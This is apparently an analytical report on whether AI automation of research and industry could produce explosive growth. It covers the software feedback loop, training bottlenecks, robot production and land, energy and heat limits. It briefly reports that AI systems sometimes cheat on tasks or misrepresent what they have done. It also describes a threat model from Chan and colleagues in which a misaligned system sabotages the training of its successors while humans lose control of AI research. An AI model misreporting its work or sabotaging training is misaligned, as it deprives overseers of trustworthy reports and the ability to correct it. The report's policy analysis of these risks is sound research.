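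Chan and colleagues list reasons the historical estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. The growth in chips probably makes them too high. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones, so researchers without growing numbers of chips might have benefited much less from it. On the other hand, the estimates treat a better system as equivalent to more researchers, which could make them too low if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. The data also describe how efficiently systems are trained, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they run, and nobody knows whether *r* is the same for both.

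### A century of progress without the loop

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade even if the software feedback loop does not last. They reason that the number of human researchers rises slowly, while the amount of work AI can do rises much faster as companies buy more chips and engineers get more out of each one. This growth has little effect on the world's total research effort while AI does only a small part of it. Once AI systems can replace human researchers, total research effort starts to grow as fast as the supply of AI.

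Suppose that human research effort doubles every 18 years, and that this is just enough to keep technology advancing at its present pace. With the same diminishing returns, research effort that doubled every 1.8 years would keep technology advancing ten times as fast. It would grow about 47-fold in a decade. This could happen without AI systems designing their successors, but companies would have to keep adding chips and power stations, and progress would slow when they stopped.

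The argument does not depend on *r* being above 1, so it is harder to refute than the argument for an explosion. But it assumes that artificial researchers can stand in for human ones across most of science, and the gains would be smaller where experiments are slow.

### Reasons the loop might stall

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea of a lasting acceleration. Two of his objections are that good ideas get harder to find and that a process with many parts cannot go much faster than its slowest part.

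History strongly supports the first objection, that ideas get harder to find. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. But *r* already accounts for this, and those fields lacked the feedback found in AI research, where better software creates more artificial researchers. The growing difficulty of finding ideas prevents an explosion only if it outweighs the growth in artificial researchers, which is the case when *r* is below 1.

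The second objection is harder to answer because *r* does not capture every bottleneck. The most obvious one it misses is experiments, since an idea for a better training method is of little use until somebody tests it, and tests use chips. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

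More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but it also makes the largest training runs more effective. If efficiency rises tenfold, a company can run its old experiments with a tenth of the computing power, but its best systems are now equivalent to ones ten times larger, and the old experiments may not show how those systems behave. The benefit then depends on whether small experiments can predict what happens in large systems. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. They also expect automated researchers to design better experiments, catch mistakes before running them and stop them as soon as the result is clear. All of this seems plausible, but it is easier to predict how a known method will behave at a larger scale than to predict which new method will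 work best there.

Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, and a system must exist before it can help design its successor. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that if every generation takes the same time to produce, progress cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements become. For that to happen, the generations would have to come closer and closer together. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train a system with ten times as much effective computing power. Companies can also improve an existing system without retraining it from scratch.

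Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies already reduce their dependence on such text by letting systems attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This approach also suits AI research, because a computer can often measure whether a change made training faster. It suits biology less well, since testing an idea may require a slow and expensive experiment. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce systems that excel at AI research but are much less capable in other fields.

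Research judgement may be the hardest part to automate. Researchers must choose which questions to pursue, notice when a result is suspiciously good, and abandon unpromising work. If AI did 90 per cent of the research instantly and people took as long as before over the remaining tenth, research would become only ten times as fast. Eth and Davidson point out that human researchers could then devote all their time to that tenth. Chan and colleagues add that in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. Even so, researchers do not know which tasks will remain hard to automate, or for how long.

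*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a paper by Davidson and three other economists, considers the loops together. In its model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. Both effects can offset diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome tasks that are hard to automate. The result gives the conditions for an explosion but does not establish that the world meets them.

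*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from the AI newsletter Interconnects, mainly disputes the assumption that AI can speed up its own development without friction, rather than pointing to any single bottleneck. It predicts that as a company uses more chips and AI systems on a problem, more of the effort will be lost or repeated. AI would become central to AI development, but progress would be closer to linear than exponential. The essay still expects AI to destabilise society within a few years, so it disagrees with those who expect an intelligence explosion mainly about the shape of the curve.

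### How much research AI does in 2026

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that its AI system, Claude, did 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. Anthropic made these measurements itself and used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

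These figures measure AI's share of the work, which is only indirect evidence of how fast research goes. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, because AI may be doing work that people would not have bothered to do. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months is still striking. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that the company had not reached the point where an AI system designs and develops its own successor, and that reaching it was not inevitable.

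Other tests have also had mixed results. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Standards for workshops can be somewhat lower than for the main programme. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, so people have to spend some of the time they save checking the work.

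*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and eight other economists, offers a direct test of the feedback, based on how much faster research becomes when AI gets a little better. The economists divide the loop into links and give each a strength. One link might be that 1 per cent better algorithms make AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and another that 1 per cent more capable AI finds improvements 0.6 per cent faster. Multiplying the two gives 0.48. The economists then add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which might be 0.3. The total, 0.78, is below 1, so growth would slow down unless people added more researchers or chips. If more capable AI helped research twice as much, the total would be 1.26, and progress would accelerate on its own. These numbers are only illustrative, but the threshold of 1 comes from the paper.

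Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. AI engineers' reports of how much AI tools help them suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain compounds to a factor of 2.4, and a 15 per cent gain to a factor of 4. The economists conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger.

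This comparison of a measured effect with a threshold is the most useful evidence on the question so far. It is also uncertain, because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them and the threshold depends on the model used to calculate it. Two of the economists work at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. In a note published by METR (2026), they describe the calculation as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

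Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI could improve rapidly at the narrow skills that make AI software more efficient, but slowly at the tasks that matter to the rest of the economy. An intelligence explosion of this kind would be dramatic inside a few companies but would not by itself displace anybody.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, which is a reason to take their views seriously, but they may also be more inclined to believe that their work is important. Seventeen of the 25 expected AI systems with advanced research abilities to stay inside the organisations that develop them. If they are right, an acceleration could be well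 under way before outsiders could measure it.

### The warning of September 2026

The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the paper by Chan and 21 co-authors on 28 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the authors, several of whom work for AI companies, wrote in a personal capacity. Their central claim is that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that this could set off an intelligence explosion. They base this timetable partly on a tentative extrapolation of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. If the recent trend holds, AI will manage months-long research projects by mid-2028.

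Chan and colleagues describe three dangers. The first is that AI could create threats faster than people can counter them. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer every dose of vaccine. The second, and the only one that requires misalignment, is that people could lose control of AI research. As they do less of it, they would have fewer chances to notice problems and would gradually lose the expertise to fix them, while a misaligned system could sabotage the training of its successors. The third is that a company or government with a small lead could pull so far ahead that courts, rivals and other states could no longer restrain it.

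The paper asks governments to do three things:

- **Find out what is happening inside the companies.** Firms would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their software improves and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as inspectors already do in nuclear power stations.
- **Prepare ways to slow the process down.** Governments could require safety measures before a company expands automated research, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. GovAI, the research centre where Chan works, calls this a speed limit. Data centres would need procedures for pausing particular research programs, and states would need ways to check that others were keeping to an agreement.
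- **Help society to adapt.** This includes emergency plans for a loss of control or a shock to employment, and AI tools that citizens and branches of government could use to detect and contest abuses.

The first request is the easiest to defend because it makes sense whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming. The data would also settle much of the dispute about *r*. Limits on research are harder to justify on present evidence. They are also easier to abuse, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except the one it favours.

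They concede that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close. They have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress, and say researchers need more data to settle whether experiments require ever more chips. AI might also become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it became superhuman in general, which would give people more time to respond.

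They concede that even after a successful explosion, AI that surpassed people at everything might not speed up technology very much. Scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would have to set up supply chains for special materials, and regulators might be slow. The economy would not grow larger until people or machines built the factories.

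## How quickly automated industry could grow

A company could run twenty million artificial researchers and still need people to mine its copper, make its chips and repair its power lines. The software feedback loop can multiply the thinking done in existing data centres, but it doesn't build more data centres. AI that surpassed people only at desk work could still invent, plan and persuade, and people might lose influence to it. To displace people physically, it would need machines that do manual work and a way to make many more of them.

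The world's stock of machines has never grown explosively, because machines need people to operate them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that anyone who keeps adding machines eventually runs short of workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving adds that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. He argues that robots would change this because factories could then build their own workforce. Physical production could then grow faster and faster, in an industrial explosion.

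In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages of industrial growth: human labour directed by AI, fully automated factories, and very small machines. They expect this growth to start after an intelligence explosion and to be slower than it. Companies have many records of office work to train AI on but few of manual work, and they would need years to manufacture millions of robots, however good the design. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a "rough research note" and express limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

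### Human labour directed by AI

In the first stage, which needs no robots, AI systems would watch manual workers through phone cameras and microphones, advise each of them in real time, and reorganise factories around what the systems learned. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three possible gains in output to get a factor of 12, which they round to about ten. Individual workers might become twice as productive, because AI would bring most of them close to the level of the best. Better-run firms might add a factor of three. People who lost office jobs and took up manual work might add a factor of two.

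The first two factors come from studies of how much workers and firms differ today. In mostly manual jobs, for example, a worker three standard deviations above the average produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. The third factor is a guess. The calculation also largely leaves out equipment. A well-directed welder still needs steel, electricity and a welding machine, so output could rise tenfold only with a much larger supply of these. In any case, the gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently a person can work.

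### Factories that build factories

In the second stage, robots and other machines take over manual work, including making robots. A large set of factories would together make the parts and machines needed to build another such set, so no single robot would need to copy itself.

The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate, using two methods, that the first doubling in an automated economy might take about a year if cheap and abundant AI ran today's physical technology.

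One estimate starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value went into new capital, the capital stock would double in about two years. By this estimate, AI managers could make the doubling two to four times as fast, so it would take a year or less.

The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. Suppose a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does six times as much work as a labourer on $40,000 a year, because it works day and night and matches the better workers. It would earn back its cost in five months. But to double the robot population in five months, builders would have to put up new factories in weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it, because AI would also replace the office staff whose pay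 makes up part of a robot's cost. They put less weight on this method than on the first. Their appendix ends with an initial doubling time of "a few years", which is vaguer than the estimate in their main text.

After that, growth could accelerate. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Industries tend to cut costs as they gain experience, and the usual measure is how many times production has to double before the cost halves. The figure is about three doublings for the economy as a whole and two to ten in energy and farming, but it has been only 0.2 for computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots and settled on a range of one to five.

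### Machines as small as insects

Small things reproduce faster than large ones, so the third stage would use ever smaller machines. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate an upper limit on speed. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build complicated equipment. Fruit flies have brains, grow from egg to adult in a week and lay up to a hundred eggs a day, so in good conditions their numbers can double in days. Rat populations take about six weeks to double.

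The flies show that something with a brain can physically multiply this quickly. But a fly eats sugars and proteins made by other organisms, and people can't instruct it to build machines such as turbines. Davidson and Hadshar concede that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software. The comparison sets an outer limit on speed but doesn't show that engineers could come close to it.

They also check whether robots would fill the Earth before their doubling times became this short. They extend the cost trends from the roughly 100,000 humanoid robots built so far to 100 trillion, running on 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Doubling times fall to a few days on their cautious assumption, a few hours on the middle one and less than a second on the aggressive one. The last result is absurd, which is a reason to distrust any cost trend extended over a billionfold increase.

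### How long a thousandfold increase would take

Suppose the first three doublings in the number of robots take a year each, and the time per doubling halves after every three doublings. The first three take 3 years, the next three 1.5 years, the next three 0.75 years, and the tenth about six and a half weeks. Ten doublings multiply the number of robots by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes about 5.4 years, compared with ten years if every doubling took a year. The table shows the years needed under other assumptions.

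| Time for the first doubling | Halves after every doubling | Halves after every three | Halves after every five | Never halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 10.8 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 years | 8.0 | 21.5 | 30 | 40 |

If the first doubling takes one year, Davidson and Hadshar's range for the acceleration gives 2 to 7.5 years. If it takes four years, which is one reading of "a few years", the result is 8 to 30 years.

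The speed that machines eventually reach has much less effect on how soon a thousandfold increase arrives. If no doubling could take less than six months, the increase would take 6.5 years instead of 5.4, so it hardly matters whether engineers can build anything like a mechanical fruit fly. Most of the time goes on the early doublings, when the builders still depend on ordinary mines, power stations and construction crews.

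Robots do only a small part of the world's physical work today, so a thousandfold increase in their number would increase the size of the economy by less than a thousandfold. The early doublings in the number of robots might barely show in economic statistics.

### A check from industrial statistics

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly the whole economy could copy itself if machines did all the work and technology did not improve. It combines government tables of what each of 398 American industries buys from the others with data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out.

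As a simplified example, suppose a million dollars' worth of mines, factories and power stations can produce $700,000 of new equipment a year, of which $100,000 replaces what has worn out. The stock then grows at 60 per cent a year and, with continuous reinvestment, doubles in about 14 months. Binder's figure for the real economy is 61 per cent a year, assuming that plants run as they do today and labour is free. The next table starts from plants staffed round the clock and adds one cost at a time.

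| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 85% | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 79% | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 70% | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 59% | 14 months |
| Consumption by people | 32% | 26 months |

The two estimates of about a year are not fully independent. Both rely on American figures for the value of equipment, and Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their preferred method.

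Binder's rates also assume an economy already geared towards growth. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output, but the fastest-growing economy would devote about 17 per cent to it. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months, but energy takes much longer because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. If people reinvest half of output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3 years. If each later doubling takes 20 months, Binder's figure for a mature automated economy that reinvests half its output, ten doublings take about 20 years, nearly four times as long as in the example above.

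Better technology would shorten this time, perhaps by much, but the model assumes full automation from the first day and a planner who always invests in the right place. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but contain "very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because Binder assumes automation and works out what follows.

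One of Binder's simpler calculations suggests that an industrial explosion would not need broad support. If investors put just 0.1 per cent of national output a year into a fully automated sector that reinvested everything it made, total output would still double in about twelve years.

### Minerals, power, chips and permits

Davidson and Hadshar respond to worries about resources by arguing that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have used less of the scarce material, found substitutes or improved mining. They also cite the human body as evidence that a capable "robot" can be made mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

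In the long run, economies have overcome shortages by opening mines and redesigning products, but those economies took decades to double and so had time to adapt. A five-year shortage is a nuisance when output grows by 3 per cent a year, but an economy that would otherwise double every year could lose several doublings to it.

Metals seem unlikely to slow growth much. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment for the same output over the first several doublings, but mining is such a small part of the economy that this and similar increases for other ores would take only about 2 percentage points off the growth rate. Oil is a bigger problem, since building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last, but burning it would do ruinous damage to the climate. Switching to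 solar power with four hours of battery storage would cut the growth rate from 79 to 45 per cent. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

Another limit on solar power, raised by a reader of *The Industrial Explosion*, is that a panel must generate as much energy as was used to make it before it adds to the energy supply. According to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a solar power industry using current technology would need about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, longer than any other industry. Binder thinks that much lighter panels, built to last a single year, might repay their energy in about ten days, but the design relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet produce at scale.

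The supply of chips may be the hardest to expand. Binder doubts that chips would hold growth back, because they account for little of the equipment an automated economy needs and more spending could make up for long lead times. Several readers disagreed, because chipmaking is extremely complex and the machines that print the most advanced chips are hard to produce quickly. Binder admits that there could be a bottleneck within one of the model's larger sectors. This is a weakness of the method, because a table of purchases records what a chip factory costs but not whether anybody could build twice as many in a year.

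In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra says that AI companies are already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their most advanced chips. She does not think TSMC is expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in a year or two. Lee doubts that automation would quickly solve this. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in workers' heads.

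Permits and laws could slow construction too. Binder argues that if one country forbids automated industry, another will allow it, and that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. This does put pressure on countries to allow automated industry, but those that allow it would still need chips and robots. As long as only a few firms can make the best chips, a few governments could withhold them.

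Weak demand might also limit growth. Another reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, enough to justify the first three or four doublings and perhaps several more. Growth far beyond that would need another motive, such as an arms race, a ruler's ambitions or the goals of AI systems.

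### What economists expect

Many economists expect much slower growth because the slowest tasks hold up the rest of production, as they can in research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. They calculate that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people to faster-improving machines, but the tasks people still do limit the gain.

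In the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, a pace at which the economy would double in under six years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay by a critic of the paper, cites two more modest figures from it: output 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. The critic expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because he thinks automation will come sooner. Jones and Tonetti describe their own numbers as preliminary.

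Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output. Binder replies that people can move to the tasks machines cannot yet do, as Eth and Davidson also argue about research. If machines could do all but one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That is a little over four doublings, and a thousandfold increase takes about ten, so growth would stall less than halfway there unless machines could do the remaining tasks by then. The example also assumes that workers can do the remaining tasks whatever their previous job was.

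Formal models show how much depends on those last tasks:

- In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), growth can run away when firms accumulate both data and capital. More production yields more data, the data let firms automate more tasks, and the new capital takes over those tasks. Neither data nor capital is enough alone.
- *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from physical tasks that output cannot do without. If computing power has a ceiling, human labour can survive simply because these tasks cost too much to automate. If computing power grows without limit, it survives when at least one of them is impossible to automate.

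Both results could be correct because they start from different assumptions about what machines can learn to do. Binder remarks that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen.

The two sides also measure different things. Economists usually forecast national income, which includes services such as haircuts and school lessons. Binder counts physical output, because manufactured goods would become so cheap that making far more of them might add little to income. In principle, national income could grow by 13 per cent a year while steel and electricity production doubled every year or two. Physical output is the better guide to the risk that industrial growth will displace people from their farmland.

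### Robots in 2026

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated current production for Epoch AI.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

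The dramatic figure for humanoids starts from a few hundred machines, and most buyers want them for research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work. Denain and Rivière consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable, since customers use them for inspection and security.

They then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. In wartime and other emergencies, sudden demand has typically multiplied the yearly growth factor of production by 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. But money could not remove every delay, and the United States still needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

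With unlimited funding, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about three million a year of one important type, and a simple humanoid needs six of them, so current output would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry used these reducers. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand reducer output ten- to thirtyfold after a surge in demand, because reducers are much easier to make than chips.

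If the surge came at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Ten million robots working round the clock could put in as many hours as about 44 million full-time workers, a small fraction of the billions of people who do physical work. The estimate assumes that ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion. It leaves out robots that build robots, which would matter more after the first few waves of production.

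Whether robots will become that useful is less certain than how fast factories could make them. Cotra thinks their main weakness is control, which better AI could fix. Lee puts more weight on their physical limits. He notes that human hands have a fine sense of touch, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying, however well it works until then. He recalls seeing delivery robots six years ago that seemed ready to spread everywhere. Their maker has grown a great deal since, but they are still not everywhere.

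Cotra and Lee disagree most sharply about when AI could sustain and expand itself without people, running its own mines, power stations and chip factories. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty, and his median estimate is fifty years. He expects that even a society run by AI would need tens of millions of people for a long time, because machines could not finish jobs such as climbing telephone poles or crawling under floors to connect cables.

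## Whether growth would take the land, energy and infrastructure that people need

Fully automated mines, power stations and chip factories would still take up space, and people already live on much of the best land. The machines could displace people even if their owners meant no harm. Machines could outbid people for land, power and materials, and their heat and pollution could make places unfit to live in. The owners could also convert the farms, water systems and houses that only people need, or stop repairing them.

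How much land, energy and infrastructure machines took from people would depend on how large the machine economy grew, and energy use is a good measure of its size. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, rather than raw materials, to limit the number of robots on Earth. They think the world could use between a thousand and ten thousand times as much energy as it does today. But that limit applies to machines, and people can live only in a much narrower range of conditions.

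### Outbidding people for land

A hectare of good farmland might produce eight tonnes of wheat a year, worth a little under $2,000. A solar farm on the same hectare might produce 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth $30,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour. Most of that pays for the panels, but the solar company can often still offer the landowner more rent than a wheat farmer can.

Solar farms have taken very little of the world's farmland because people need only a limited amount of electricity. A machine economy would use more and more as it grew. As solar panels spread across farmland, food would become scarcer and more expensive. Farmers could then pay more for land, but only as long as their customers could pay more for food, which people whose wages had fallen below the cost of living could not do.

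Landowners would benefit from this, but their tenants and the people who used to eat the wheat grown on the land would not. Something similar happened in the Scottish Highlands in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when landlords evicted tenants to make room for sheep, which were more profitable.

Even people who kept their incomes could become unable to afford land. In the earlier example of displacement, people end up with as much output as before, but the supply of land has not grown, and they have to bid for it against owners with 999 times as much to spend. They could still buy as many manufactured goods as before, or far more.

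A common reply is that machines and people would both gain from trading with each other. This follows the principle of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both benefit from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky objects that the principle assumes both sides go on existing, and does not show that people's work is worth more to the stronger side than the land they live on. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but they often took it. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares people to horses in *But why would the AI kill us?*. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and those that remain are mostly kept because people like them.

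Outbidding is the easiest kind of displacement to prevent, because it works through markets, which governments can regulate. Governments could reserve farmland for food, guarantee every household some electricity, or give every citizen a share of the machine economy's income. But they would have to keep these rules in force while the businesses that wanted to change them became thousands of times richer.

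### How much heat the planet can take

Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, but at present this hardly affects the climate. The world uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has an effect of roughly 3.9 watts per square metre, about a hundred times as much.

Now suppose that energy use rises a thousandfold and that none of the energy comes from sunlight. The Earth's surface measures about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the heat released would be

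(20 × 10¹² W × 1,000) ÷ (5.1 × 10¹⁴ m²) ≈ 39 W per square metre,

or ten times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide.

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates the same amount back into space. To get rid of another 39 watts per square metre, it would have to radiate 16 per cent more. A body's radiation increases with the fourth power of its temperature, and the fourth root of 1.16 is about 1.04, so the Earth's temperature would have to rise by about 4 per cent. The Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvin (−18°C), so it would have to warm by about 10 degrees.

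The 10-degree figure leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Doubling carbon dioxide would cause a little over 1 degree of warming without such feedbacks and about 3 degrees with them. The same ratio would turn 10 degrees into more than 25, although nobody knows whether it would hold in such a different climate. Even 10 degrees would make much of the tropics too hot for people to work outdoors for large parts of the year.

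Any source that brings new energy to the Earth's surface adds heat in this way, including nuclear fission, fusion, and solar power that satellites collect in space and beam to the ground. Burning coal and gas adds both heat and carbon dioxide. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. They still cause some warming if they are darker than the surface they cover, such as ice or pale desert.

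Davidson and Hadshar warn that the Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced significantly more energy than it receives from the Sun. This puts the danger point too high. A hundredfold increase in energy use would already warm the planet as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide, and even a thousandfold increase would equal only about a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If energy use doubled every year, it would take little more than three years to go from a hundredfold to a thousandfold increase, which leaves very little time to notice the warming and agree on a limit.

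More efficient machines could avoid the heat by letting output grow much faster than energy use. Engineers could also reflect sunlight away from the Earth, but offsetting 39 watts per square metre would mean removing about a sixth of the sunlight the planet absorbs, which crops need too. Waste heat stops as soon as the power stations shut down, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

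### Solar power and land

An economy that used only sunlight could avoid most of this warming, but it would need a lot of land. The ground receives a little under 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. Ordinary panels turn about a fifth of that into electricity, so a square metre of panel supplies at most about 40 watts. The table compares the warming from energy sources other than sunlight with the area that panels would cover if they supplied all the energy.

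| Energy use compared with today | Warming before feedbacks, if none comes from sunlight | Area of panels, if all of it comes from sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.01°C | 0.5 million km² (about the size of Spain) |
| 10 times | 0.1°C | 5 million km² (3 per cent of all land) |
| 100 times | 1°C | 50 million km² (a third of all land) |
| 1,000 times | 10°C | 500 million km² (nearly the whole planet, seas included) |
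| 10,000 times | 70°C | more than the planet has |

These areas assume panels laid edge to edge. Real solar farms leave gaps between the rows and need several times as much land for the same power. Better panels would reduce the land needed, but even perfect ones could supply only five times as much power as ordinary ones from the same area.

World energy use could grow tenfold on solar power without taking any farmland. Solar panels covering the Sahara, about 9 million square kilometres, would supply some 18 times the energy the world uses now. At a hundredfold increase, the panels would cover about as much land as all the world's crops and pastures do today. Some could float on the sea or stand in deserts, but by then farmland would be in demand because much of it is flat, sunny and close to existing roads and power lines.

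The same calculation can be applied to the 100 trillion robots imagined by Davidson and Hadshar, about 12,500 for every person. They would run on 5 per cent of the Earth's sunlight. At 40 watts per square metre, that would take about 250 million square kilometres of panels, more than one and a half times the Earth's land area. The figure of 100 trillion is adequate as a theoretical ceiling, but reaching it would leave almost no room for farming.

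A growing machine economy would therefore have to heat the planet, cover more of its surface or expand into space. Expanding into space would remove the limit, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. But industry would have to grow large on Earth before it could build much in space, and launching a factory would at first cost far more than buying farmland for it.

### Neglecting what only people need

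Machines and people both use power lines, roads and ports, so a machine economy would maintain them. It would have little use for sewers, schools, hospitals, supermarkets or clean drinking water. Companies now help pay for these through wages and taxes, and they benefit because they need healthy workers who live nearby. A company that used only machines would no longer have that reason to pay.

Much of this infrastructure also costs nearly the same however many people use it. Suppose a town's water system costs $10 million a year to run and serves 100,000 households, which each pay $100 a year. If a data-centre company buys up most of the town and 80,000 households leave, the remaining 20,000 must pay $500 each. Some of them can't afford it and move away, so the price rises again. Eventually the water system shuts down, even though nobody set out to cut off the supply.

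People could lose infrastructure faster through its conversion to other uses than through neglect. A reservoir that supplies a city can cool a data centre, and a factory that makes tractors can make robots. Each conversion might be sensible, with the owner properly paid. But if many owners convert at once, a region could lose its farm suppliers, grain stores and food lorries, and it would then be unable to feed itself even if some of its fields remained.

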